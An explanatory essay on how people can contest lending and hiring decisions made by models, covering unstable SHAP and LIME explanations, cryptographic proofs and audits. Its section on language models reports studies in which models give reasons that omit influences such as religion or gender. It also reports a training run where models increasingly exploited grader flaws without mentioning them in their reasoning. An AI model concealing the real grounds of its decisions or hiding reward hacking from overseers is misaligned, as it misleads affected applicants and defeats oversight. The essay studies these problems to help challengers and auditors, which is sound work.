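With full access, the auditor has the model, the code, the stated standard and the random seeds, which are the numbers that let a program reproduce its random choices. When the provider claimed to choose by distance, the auditor could rerun everything and find better explanations that the provider had passed over. When the provider claimed to choose by the number of changes, many candidates tied. None of the first ten cases revealed anything, and only 8 of the first 100 did. If 8% of cases are revealing, an auditor who checks ten at random has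 a 43% chance of finding none, and would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If the provider withholds the seeds, the auditor has to judge whether the explanations look suspiciously poor. The researchers ran DiCE with many different seeds, sometimes letting it change any fact and sometimes barring changes to sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the restricted version needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one. DiCE tries random changes and stops at the first that works, so a narrower search can produce shorter explanations by chance. An honest provider with an unlucky seed could therefore look worse than a dishonest one.

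An auditor who sees only the explanations can hardly ever detect cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is impossible if the provider could have used any model, method and standard. It is more feasible if the provider has committed to a simple model. Suppose a lender says it uses a weighted sum, and two refused customers compare their letters. One would have been accepted with a higher income and the other with a lower one. In a weighted sum, more income either always helps or always hurts, so the lender's account of its model cannot be true.

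### Whether a fixed method would remove the choice

A regulator could require all lenders to use the same explanation method, settings and reference data, so that a lender could no longer pick a different explanation for each dispute. The lender would still choose its model, but it couldn't easily design the model around one person's complaint, because it uses that model for thousands of customers and loses money if the predictions are poor. Bordt and colleagues' objection is much weaker under such a rule, although the lender's choice of model can still affect the explanations in all its letters, as the Adult-Income results showed.

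Hinns and colleagues likewise recommend common standards for each industry, with seeds declared in advance. But a consistent standard can still hide what a challenger needs. For example, a rule that letters may mention only facts an applicant can change would suit recourse, but no letter would mention sex or race. A lender that followed this rule would rank its explanations honestly, and would not meet the definition of cherry-picking unless someone showed that the rule itself was unsound. Hinns and colleagues expressly leave open whether a rule is fair, which a regulator concerned with contestation would have to decide before setting the rule for everyone.

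A single method can also give different explanations when it relies on random samples, as SHAP often does. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and the same applicant from the German Credit data. The model had refused this applicant with high confidence. In one run, the top three factors were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

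That applicant was unusual. With the same kind of neural network, the leading factor on the German Credit data stayed first in about 96% of runs. But on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs gave different leading factors 42.9% of the time. The researchers had drawn only 100 people for each reference sample, a size common in SHAP's tutorials.

A regulator can deal with this problem by prescribing the seed or, where possible, an exact calculation. Tree-based models allow an exact calculation, and Thackshanaramana got identical results from ten runs. But a method can give consistent results that still differ from those calculated with the full reference data. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random sample with a small number of typical profiles, which made repeated runs much more alike. On the data from 45,000 borrowers, the top three factors from this method still differed from the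 full-data result by more than the researchers' threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

### Whether agreement is evidence

A challenger might instead ask for several explanations and rely on the reasons they share. If every reasonable method names a bankruptcy as the main factor, the lender gained nothing by choosing one method over another. This agreement is useful, but it is weaker than it looks when the methods share assumptions. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study of American consumer lending, makes the related point that a good tool should not agree with one that picks factors at random.

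Disagreement doesn't prove that one of the methods is wrong, either. Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two attributions is correct usually depends on which assumptions one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist of what anyone reporting an attribution should disclose, which would help a challenger's expert. If two programs calculate the same quantity with the same model, reference group and treatment of missing facts, they should get the same result, so a difference points to an error or a poor approximation. If the assumptions differ, the expert can argue about which ones suit the legal question. For the woman who earned 20,000, one setting suits the question of whether the formula used her sex, and the other may draw attention to the effect of unequal pay.

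*GRANITE* (2026) describes a way to make explanation methods agree more often. It attributes their disagreement to interactions and correlations between inputs, and divides the data into regions where both are weak. This may give clearer explanations, but a lender that chose the regions would have another choice it could make in its own favour.

Agreement between different models is less relevant to someone contesting a decision. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations across several models and treating no single explanation as definitive if the average is below 0.5. That warning is reasonable for a researcher studying what predicts default, but a refused applicant needs to know what the lender's model relied on, even if every other model would have relied on something else. FinRegLab draws the same distinction.

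The explanations of two models can also look alike even when one of the models is worthless. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on real breast cancer diagnoses and another of the same type on random diagnoses. The first was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

Having many possible explanations can sometimes help a challenger. The lender's power comes largely from sending only one. If it had to hand over all 100 counterfactuals, most applicants would find the list useless, but a lawyer could search it for one that changed only the applicant's sex.

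### From small datasets to real lenders

The German Credit data cover only about 1,000 people, 70% of whom are good risks. A lender that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time, but the two models Bordt and colleagues trained were right only 76% and 74% of the time. Models that have learned so little could easily differ in ways that a bank's better models would not.

The newer studies give little reason to expect more data to solve the problem. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on one kind of neural network, the top three factors differed by more than the study's threshold in 28% of comparisons for the German Credit data, and in 24% and 49% for two datasets of about 45,000 people each. In Thackshanaramana's study, the average rank correlation between tree-based models and logistic regression fell to 0.287 on datasets with more than 50 features. The problem also extends beyond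 tables of personal data. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines it in a system that detects floods in satellite radar images.

FinRegLab's study comes closest to real lending. It used credit bureau records of about 650,000 American card applicants, with 652 features each. In an overview of its findings, FinRegLab (2023) reports that some tools can reliably identify the features that matter for regulatory purposes, even in complex models, and maintains that researchers can evaluate such tools without knowing the "true" explanation. These findings seriously qualify the Tübingen argument because they mean that some explanations are demonstrably better than others for a given legal purpose.

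The two positions are compatible, however, because FinRegLab asked whether good tools exist, and Bordt and colleagues asked how a lender with something to hide would choose among the available tools. FinRegLab notes that many features are highly correlated and play a similar role in the model. Two tools might name different measures of card debt, for example, but lead to the same sentence in a letter, so the applicant would never see some of the disagreement found in the experiments.

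None of these studies shows that lenders select explanations to protect themselves. To find out, researchers would need to compare the explanations in a lender's letters with those it rejected, and a lender that had done this would be unlikely to keep the rejected ones.

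## When a language model states its own reasons

A lender that uses SHAP or LIME explains its model's scores with a separate program. If the lender uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same system can read the application, refuse it and write the reasons. The reasons can be fluent and specific, for example that the applicant's debts are high for their income and that two years of credit history is too short to make up for those debts.

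SHAP's results depend on choices the lender makes, but they at least come from running the model on different inputs. A language model generates its reasons as it does any other text, by predicting one word after another, and they may leave out the fact that led to the decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can influence the answer, but it can also leave out something that influenced the answer more.

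### Changing one fact in the file

Someone who can run the model can test its reasons by altering the file:

1. Run the original file many times and record the decisions and the reasons.
2. Change one fact, such as a first name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the altered file equally often and compare the share of approvals.
4. Check whether the reasons mention the fact that changed.

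A tester can change one fact in a file, such as the name, and run each version many times. If the decisions shift and the model's stated reasons never mention that fact, the reasons are incomplete. Each version needs repeated runs because a language model can give different answers to the same file, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive. For example, if a model approves 60% of the time whichever name is on the file, and the tester runs each version only once, the two decisions will differ 48% of the time by chance alone.

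In *Walk the Talk?*, for example, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was 54, intelligent and compassionate. The other was 26, liked helping people and was good at solving problems. The researchers asked 100 times, then swapped the candidates' genders and asked again.

| Candidates | Chose the 54-year-old | Chose the 26-year-old | Explanations citing gender |
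|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 54, woman of 26 | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Woman of 54, man of 26 | 70% | 30% | 0% |

The model preferred the woman both times, crediting the younger woman with problem-solving skills in one explanation and the older woman with life and work experience in another. A rejected candidate who saw only one of these explanations would have found it reasonable.

To measure how much a fact matters, Matton and colleagues compare the model's answers before and after the change. If p(y) is the original share of answer y and q(y) the share after the change, the effect is

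Σ q(y) · ln(q(y) / p(y))

This is zero if the shares stay the same. For the nurses it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, while the share of explanations that cite gender is zero. The researchers calculate both numbers for every fact in a question and score the explanations' faithfulness by the correlation between them. A score of 1 means the explanations cite facts in proportion to their effect.

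The test used 30 ambiguous questions that invite stereotypes, with 50 answers to each version. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 and the more advanced GPT-4o scored 0.56, though with so few questions the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the effect of what appeared to be safety training, which made it decline to choose between two people when the question mentioned details such as their wealth. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise GPT-3.5's higher score even though its explanations concealed social bias more often. A challenger is better off asking about the particular fact they suspect influenced the decision than relying on the overall score.

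### Loans, job applications and university places

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on decisions about people, in which seven language models were given 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Another language model suggested facts that might sway the decisions and wrote two versions of each file, one with the fact and the other without it or with its opposite.

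If, among *n* applicants, *a* succeed only with the first version and *b* only with the second, the effect is (*a* − *b*)/*n*. The researchers reported a hidden influence if the difference between *a* and *b* was too large to be chance and the model cited the fact in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the refusal, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the approval. Across all 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

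A US lender that copied such a refusal into an adverse action notice could break the rule that the stated reasons must be accurate. The ratio in the letter would be correct, so someone checking it against the file would find no error.

In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans, mostly by 3 to 5 points, without citing gender or race as a reason. A man may therefore have grounds for complaint but would find no sign of this in the stated reasons. Few challengers would think to test for some of the other influences. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 points more often when the application had a formal tone, which could disadvantage people writing in a second language.

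These results show that hidden influences exist, but they don't establish that any lender or employer discriminated unlawfully. The loan and university files were synthetic, and a program that rewrites a file can change more than the intended fact. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed facts for this reason. The newest models may also behave differently.

The test is also limited for someone contesting a decision because it counts a fact as disclosed even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. For example, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes called demographic details in loan applications "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If changing those details still changed its decisions, the statement would be false and a challenger would want to know, but the test would classify it the same way as an honest admission that the details mattered.

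*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tests small language models on real US mortgage applications and finds that changing an applicant's neighbourhood from White to minority leads the models to add reasons for refusal. The real lender had not given most of these reasons. The study measures the overlap between the model's reasons and the lender's by dividing the number they share by the number of different reasons on either list. If the lender cites only debt and the model cites debt, credit history and collateral, the overlap is 1/3. In three models the overlap was lower for minority neighbourhoods, though only by 0.008 to 0.023 on average, and a fourth showed no difference under the standard instructions. An applicant could dispute each added reason without suspecting that the address had prompted it, so a tester should compare the reasons as well as the approvals and refusals.

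### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

A company that finds embarrassing statements in its model's reasoning might train the model not to make them. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed a small training run in which the grader could see that reasoning. Google looked at how often the model exploited flaws in the grading to get a high score instead of doing the task properly, and whether it mentioned doing so.

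Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score. If a grader that penalises shortcuts can read the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or taking it without mentioning it. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

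In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which supports Google's view that the pressure had caused it to stop mentioning them. But this was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, and it concerned shortcuts, not decisions about people. It shows that pressure on a model's stated reasons can change those reasons without improving its behaviour. A lender that penalised its model for mentioning an applicant's neighbourhood could get the same result, with letters that leave out the neighbourhood and decisions that still depend on it.

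A developer can also put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the training reward for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, and also affected two other models. This does not show that the models' stated reasons became less honest. But a lender that rents a model may not know about such an error, and the applicant is even less likely to know.

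### Why stated reasons are still worth having

A model's stated reasons sometimes include the improper ground, which gives a challenger something specific to investigate. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Grok 4.1 Fast commented on one race-related factor in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one response, Grok wrote that an applicant called Shanice was a "likely underrepresented minority based on name". In university admissions, it sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour. A mention of race would justify running the file again under another name, though it doesn't prove that race changed the decision.

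There is also evidence that stated reasons are informative in general. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of people or situations and asked, for example, whether an employee would soon leave their job. Other language models, acting as observers, then predicted how each model would answer about a similar case. The researchers compared the observers' accuracy with and without the model's explanation:

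gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the error. Raising accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, removes 6 of the 20 points of error, or 30%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

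These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. A model that follows its stated reasons in most cases will be fairly predictable, even if a person's religion, which the model doesn't mention, changes a few decisions in every hundred. The explanations would help people understand the model as a whole but could still mislead those affected in those few cases.

A specific reason is also easy to check against the file. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small language models answer quiz questions by choosing among short profiles, then asked them what was missing from a profile they had ruled out. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints named something the profile actually contained. If a model's stated reason for refusing a loan is that the file has no proof of income, and the proof is on page three, the applicant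 can show the error without access to the model.

If the fact is missing, a tester can add it and ask the model again. In one of Rastogi's comparisons, adding the missing fact changed the model's answer to a favorable one about 3.6 times as often as adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, counting only the questions where the two had different effects. But the experiment's main planned comparison showed no clear effect, and neither did a repetition with other models. Supplying the information requested in a letter may therefore not change the decision, even when the letter describes the file correctly.

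### The records a challenger needs

A person who complains about a refusal may receive a new explanation that the company has asked the model to write. This is just another output, and it may differ from what the model wrote at the time. The challenger should ask for the records of the original decision instead:

- **The exact input.** This includes the application and anything the company's software added, such as a credit report or search results. An error may have entered the file there.
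- **The instructions.** Arcuschin and colleagues secretly told a model to favour certain applicants and hide this in its reasoning. Their test caught 34 of 40 such cases. Anyone who could read the instructions would have caught all of them.
- **The model version and settings.** Matton and colleagues identified GPT-4o by its release date, 13 May 2024, because a later version under the same name can behave differently. The settings determine how much chance affects the output. Rastogi made the models always pick the likeliest next word, and all 1,264 repeat runs on unaltered questions gave the same choice.
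- **The logs.** They should contain the model's complete original output, any written reasoning the system recorded, and any later changes by software or staff.

With these records, an expert can repeat the decision on altered files if the company still has the model and the challenger has a right to test it. The expert should also make an irrelevant change, such as a different house number, to see how much any edit changes the result. Rastogi found that even an irrelevant sentence shifted the model's choice more when it appeared in the profile the model had criticised than in another.

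The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If a model approves a borderline file about 60% of the time, 100 runs of each version give a difference with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is enough to detect the preference for women in the nurse example, but not a gap of 4 points. To reduce the standard error to 2 points, the expert would need about 1,200 runs of each. A litigant should test their own file, because an average gap of 4 points could come from large effects on a few borderline applicants and none on the rest. A regulator needs many files. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a hiring audit, used 24,024 pairs of résumés per model to compare Black and White applicants.

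Companies can run these tests themselves, but a challenger may not get to see the results. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an organisation's altered-file test of its own hiring software. The organisation keeps the instructions and audit report internal and reviews outside requests for them case by case. A rejected applicant would need permission to see them from the organisation whose decision they want to dispute.

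## ExpProof: proving that an explanation was computed correctly

A company can prove certain facts about its model while keeping the model secret. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use such proofs to let a bank's customer check an explanation without seeing the model. They respond to Bordt and colleagues by addressing two things that a customer cannot find out alone.

One question is whether the bank explained the model that made the decision. It could decide with one model and explain another, use a different model for certain applicants, or replace the model after an audit. The other question is whether the bank followed the explanation method it names. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for altered copies of a case, uses random numbers and several settings that the bank controls. Researchers have suggested checking whether many explanations are consistent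 with one another, but a refused applicant has only one explanation.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

ExpProof combines two tools from cryptography. The first is a commitment, a short code that the bank computes from the model's weights and publishes. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the bank cannot feasibly find different weights that produce the same code.

The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) introduces the idea with a program that uses income to decide who can receive a benefit. A citizen could prove that they qualify without revealing their income. Software translates the program into a long list of equations, and the citizen proves that they know numbers that satisfy all of them. An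 honest proof always passes the check, and a proof of a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows how the tools work together through the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. The insurer publishes a commitment to the model that an auditor has tested. With each later decision, it sends the customer a proof that the decision came from that model. If it switched to another model, it could no longer produce a valid proof.

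### How the customer gets a checked explanation

ExpProof extends this from the decision to the explanation:

1. Before anyone applies, the bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The model's general structure, such as the number of layers in a neural network, is public.
2. The bank fixes LIME's settings, including the number of altered copies. It can publish the settings or commit to them.
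3. The bank chooses a secret random number and publishes a commitment to it. When the customer requests a decision, they send a random number of their own. The sum of the two numbers determines the altered copies.
4. The bank calculates the decision and the explanation, along with a proof that both came from the committed model, the fixed settings and that sum.
5. The customer's software checks the proof against the published commitments.

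The third step prevents one form of explanation hacking. The bank has to commit to its number before it sees the customer's, so it cannot rerun LIME with new random numbers until it likes the result.

Repeating all of LIME inside the proof would be slow. LIME's last step searches for the weights w with the smallest error l(w), where the error includes a penalty that keeps the explanation short. Instead of repeating that search, the bank proves that its result is close to the best possible one. It supplies a number g that no choice of weights could get below, and the proof shows that

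l(w) − g ≤ ε

Yadav and colleagues set ε to 0.001. If g were 0.2500, an error of 0.2504 would pass, because other weights could reduce it by at most 0.0004, which is less than ε.

### What the proofs cost

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on the Adult-Income, German Credit and credit card default datasets, which have 14 to 23 facts about each person. The neural networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 altered copies and listed five factors. For the neural networks, a server with 64 processors produced each proof in at most about 1.5 minutes. Each proof was at most 13 kilobytes and took at most 0.12 seconds to check. The software needs rounded weights, which lowered the networks' accuracy by about 1%.

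A separate test on the credit card data shows how the time grows with the size of the network.

| Layers | Proving the model's answers | Proving the other steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 seconds | 83 seconds | 125 seconds |
| 20 | 179 seconds | 85 seconds | 264 seconds |
| 40 | 319 seconds | 88 seconds | 407 seconds |

The total for two layers exceeds the 1.5-minute maximum reported for networks of that size, so the table is a better guide to the growth than to the exact times. Most of the growth comes from proving the model's answers, because the bank has to prove one for every altered copy. Yadav and colleagues cite 15 minutes for proving one answer from a 13-billion-parameter language model. If each of 300 copies needed its own proof of that kind, one explanation would take about 75 hours. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the four vendors it examined offers such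 proofs, and that they are still far too expensive to be commercially viable for the most advanced models. For now, the technique is practical mainly for small models that work with tables of personal data, such as credit-scoring models.

Some applicants may need a slower variant called BorderLIME. If someone is so far from approval that the model also refuses all 300 altered copies, LIME's formula cannot show what separates a refusal from an approval. BorderLIME first searches for a nearby case that the model would approve, then explains the decision around that case. In the tests, its explanations matched the model at least as well as LIME's. Producing a proof took 4.9 minutes instead of 1.2, but that is still short for someone considering a lawsuit.

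### What a valid proof leaves open

The customer's software needs the input data to check the proof, so the bank has to show the customer the values it used. This alone would have helped the applicant whose lender had overlooked an old account, because the applicant would have seen two years of credit history instead of five. But the proof does not check whether the values are true. If the applicant missed the mistake, the proof would still correctly confirm that the model refuses people with two years of history.

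A commitment also binds the bank to its model whether or not the model is lawful. Yadav and colleagues assume that the bank trained the model honestly, and they acknowledge that ExpProof cannot help if the bank trained a biased model to produce harmless-looking explanations. Ruling this out would require a separate proof about the training, and other researchers are developing such proofs.

Yadav and colleagues also assume that LIME's settings are chosen honestly. If the bank publishes the settings, a challenger's expert can criticise them, but if it publishes only a cryptographic commitment to them, the expert cannot see them. A narrow and a wide neighbourhood may both be reasonable settings yet give opposite results, and the bank could then produce a valid proof for either.

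Despite these limits, ExpProof could help with a problem that the Court of Justice left unresolved in the Dun & Bradstreet case. With a commitment and a proof, CK could have checked that her score came from the formula the company had committed to, without seeing the formula or the comparison cases the expert had asked for. A commitment would also help if a lender replaced its model before the case came to court. If the lender had kept the old model and handed it over, a judge could check that it matched the published commitment.

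### Testing the decisions directly

An examiner with query access may not need such proofs, since Bordt and colleagues would advise her to ignore the explanations and test the decisions. She could submit applicants she chose and compare how often the system approves women and men, or how often it wrongly refuses each group. Some of her tests might resemble LIME or SHAP, but she would design and run them herself. Bordt and colleagues would give the same advice even if she had the source code and training data.

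This is good advice for an examiner who can query the model. A LIME explanation in ExpProof summarises the model's outputs for 300 cases, and she could query those cases and any others. But the advice doesn't help a customer who cannot submit queries. ExpProof lets that customer check whether the explanation came from the system, which Bordt and colleagues thought impossible without queries.

Queries also leave some legally important questions open. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out what query access can establish. Queries reveal how a system responds to the values someone enters, but not whether the values in a customer's file are right. They also don't reveal why a lender chose a factor, which American challengers now have to show under Regulation B if the factor looks neutral.

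An examiner also has to choose which queries to run. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person can be combined in more than a million ways, so even an unreliable explanation may be a useful hint about where to start. A more serious difficulty is that she learns how the system decides customers' cases only if it treats her queries the same way.

### Audits of a company that may not answer honestly

Since regulators usually have to announce an audit, a company could prepare different answers for it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines what an auditor can still guarantee. The auditor has cases with known correct answers, such as past borrowers who did or did not repay, and checks whether the company's answers favour one group and whether they contradict the known answers more often than a competent model would. Answers that look fair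 but contain too many errors suggest that the company altered them for the audit.

The collection has to remain secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the second check gives no protection if the company knows what the auditor expects. The check's strength also depends on two distances from the known answers: δ, the distance to the nearest set of answers that treats both groups equally, and τ, the largest distance the auditor tolerates. Under simplifying assumptions, the probability of detecting altered answers is 0 if δ = 0 and 1 if δ = τ. If the known answers already treat the groups equally, removing a gap from the company's answers brings them closer to the known ones, so the auditor sees nothing wrong. A large gap in the known answers forces the company to contradict many of them to appear fair.

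In experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, the difference a company could hide fell to zero for a model that recognised smiles, but some could still be hidden in the other three experiments. Smiles are easy to recognise, so an honest company's model makes few mistakes and the auditor can be strict. Predicting repayment is harder, so an auditor of credit decisions has to tolerate more errors and will miss more hidden differences. Credit auditors also can't check whether people whom every lender refused would have repaid.

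Even an honest audit covers only the model that the auditor tested. Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair a company's decisions could become after it has passed. The auditor records the decisions about B people, and the company must keep those decisions but may change all others. Let N be the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap between the groups if the company reversed them, and s the size of the larger group. The gap can then grow by at least

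max((N − B) / s, 0)

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, a gap of 10 points. Reversing any of the 400 refusals of men or 500 approvals of women would widen the gap, so N is 900. The table shows how much the gap could grow. In the last column, the auditor must check equal numbers of women and men, and the gap among those checked must be within five points of the true gap.

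| People checked | Auditor chooses freely | Auditor needs a balanced, representative sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 points | 84 points |
| 500 | 40 points | 61 points |
| 900 | 0 points | 38 points |

An auditor who chooses freely can concentrate on the 900 people whose decisions matter most. A representative sample gives a better estimate of the current gap but protects fewer of those people from a later change.

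These figures describe the worst case, in which the company can change any decision and doesn't care about accuracy. A lender that approved nearly all men and hardly any women would lose money and attract complaints. Verma and colleagues also tested logistic regression and neural networks, which could not deviate as far as the formula allows. On the COMPAS data, a logistic regression model could change very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. The formula is still a good reason not to treat one passed audit as a lasting guarantee.

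Commitments could provide the missing guarantee if the company had to prove that each later decision came from the audited model. According to Luck and colleagues, the audit result extends to new customers only if the auditor's test data are independent of the model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider cryptographic methods more intrusive and technically restrictive than their own approach, and note that companies have yet to adopt them. Until they do, auditors will have to return regularly or monitor the system in use.

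### Finding explanations that name the wrong factor

An auditor may also want to know whether a company's explanations are false. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called AXE, which does not need a correct explanation for comparison.

AXE tests whether the factors given in an explanation are enough to predict the model's decisions. Suppose a lender approves all men and refuses all women, but its explanations give income as the main factor. For each applicant, AXE finds the people with the closest incomes, ignoring all other factors, and predicts the decision that most of them received. If these predictions are right for 70 of 100 applicants, the explanations score 0.70. Explanations that gave sex as the main factor would score 1.

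Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that decided by race or sex alone but were designed to make LIME or SHAP name a harmless factor. The data concerned credit, reoffending and crime rates. AXE scored explanations that named the real factor between 0.96 and 1, and those that named the harmless one between 0.68 and 0.77, so it ranked the correct explanation higher for all ten models. Two older measures, which alter a person's data and record how much the model's output changes, were wrong in half of their 20 comparisons. Altering the data can create unrealistic cases, in which these models behaved differently, whereas AXE uses only real cases.

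The test was easy in some respects, because each model relied on a single factor, while a real lender's model may use dozens. AXE also measures how well a factor predicts the decisions, not whether the model uses it. If a lender decided by income alone and nearly all women in its data earned less than the men, explanations that named sex would score almost as well as those that named income. To find out which factor the model used, an auditor would need query access, so that they could change only the applicant's sex and see whether the decision changed.

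Rawal and colleagues' measure, AXE, also requires the data and decisions of many people, so someone with a single refusal letter cannot use it. An auditor who has those records could instead compare the approval rates of men and women, as Bordt and colleagues would advise. AXE is more useful for showing that a lender's stated reasons are false. Giving false reasons would breach the US rules on adverse action notices even if the refusal was lawful.

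## Proposals to give challengers evidence and test queries

Someone contesting a single refusal from a lender needs evidence about their own case. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what that evidence must show before the lender should reverse its decision, and they begin by defining what makes a decision wrong.

### What makes a refusal wrong

A lender wants to approve the people who will repay. It can't know who they are, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and approves those above a threshold. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, p(x) the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's true data x, and τ the lender's threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of wrongful refusal:

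- **Normatively contestable:** y = 1, so the applicant would have repaid.
- **Epistemically contestable:** p(x) > τ, so the applicant's true data justified an approval.

The lender doesn't know p, so it applies a model's estimate of p to the data in its file, which may differ from x. An error can therefore come from the model or from the file.

Suppose a lender requires an 80% probability of repayment, and its model estimates 75% for an applicant. If the applicant's true probability is 85%, the refusal is epistemically contestable, even if they would later have lost their job and defaulted. If the true probability is 70%, the refusal is epistemically correct, but it is still normatively contestable if the applicant is one of the 70 in 100 who would have repaid.

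Both definitions hold the lender to its own standard. They don't cover complaints that a threshold of 80% is too strict or that the data reflect past discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender committed to its own principles should give way to an argument based on them.

### Why an odd explanation proves little

People often hope to find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit data. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances. This seems absurd, and the applicant might take it as proof that the refusal was wrong.

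A counterfactual showing that the model would refuse a loan but approve a larger one proves only that the model is wrong about one of the two, and the mistake may be approving the larger loan. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with an artificial example in which the only data about each applicant is a number x, their true probability of repayment. The approval threshold is 0.5, and the model estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. For an applicant with x = 0.2, it estimates 0.4 and correctly refuses. For one with x = 0.26, it estimates 0.52 and wrongly approves. A counterfactual would show the first applicant that a tiny change leads to approval, but the model's error is approving the second applicant.

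LIME can prove even less. At x = 0.6, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability increases. An applicant who noticed this would have found a real fault in the model but not a wrong decision, because the model correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

The same limit applies to Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that almost always determine the model's decision. In a simpler tree, the model refused all 83 training cases with a certain current-account status and a loan of more than 31 months. An applicant with good savings could object that savings should outweigh these facts. If the objection is sound, the model is wrong about some people who match the anchor and have good savings, but not necessarily about this applicant. The refused applicant in the example was a good risk, but the anchor could not be used to prove it.

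Most models make some mistakes, so an error about a similar case is a weak reason to reverse a decision. It may still be a good reason to start a review, which is all Huang and Grote require of a contestable decision. A lender that refuses 1,344 but would grant 1,382 should at least have someone look at the file.

### Wrong records and overlooked facts

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is a wrong entry that changed the result. If a loan applicant proves the correct value and the model approves the corrected file, the lender has to reverse its decision or reject its own model. To make this argument, applicants need to see their recorded data and run the model on a limited number of altered files, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access. The argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected file, so it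 is hard to combine with a claim that the model is unreliable.

The lender may also have overlooked a fact that would overturn the result. Similarly, a student whom software accuses of cheating can produce drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. The accusation may have been reasonable given the submitted text alone, but not once the professor has seen the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that giving an ideal predictor more facts does not increase its wrong decisions on average, because it can ignore facts that don't help.

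In practice, the lender has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant must explain why it changes the probability of repayment and negotiate with the lender. The proof also assumes that the predictor has the new facts about everyone, but applicants will submit only those that help them. A lender can reasonably allow for this selection, but it can't refuse to examine the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues consider new evidence especially important when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person is uncertain.

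### Ten models that split six to four

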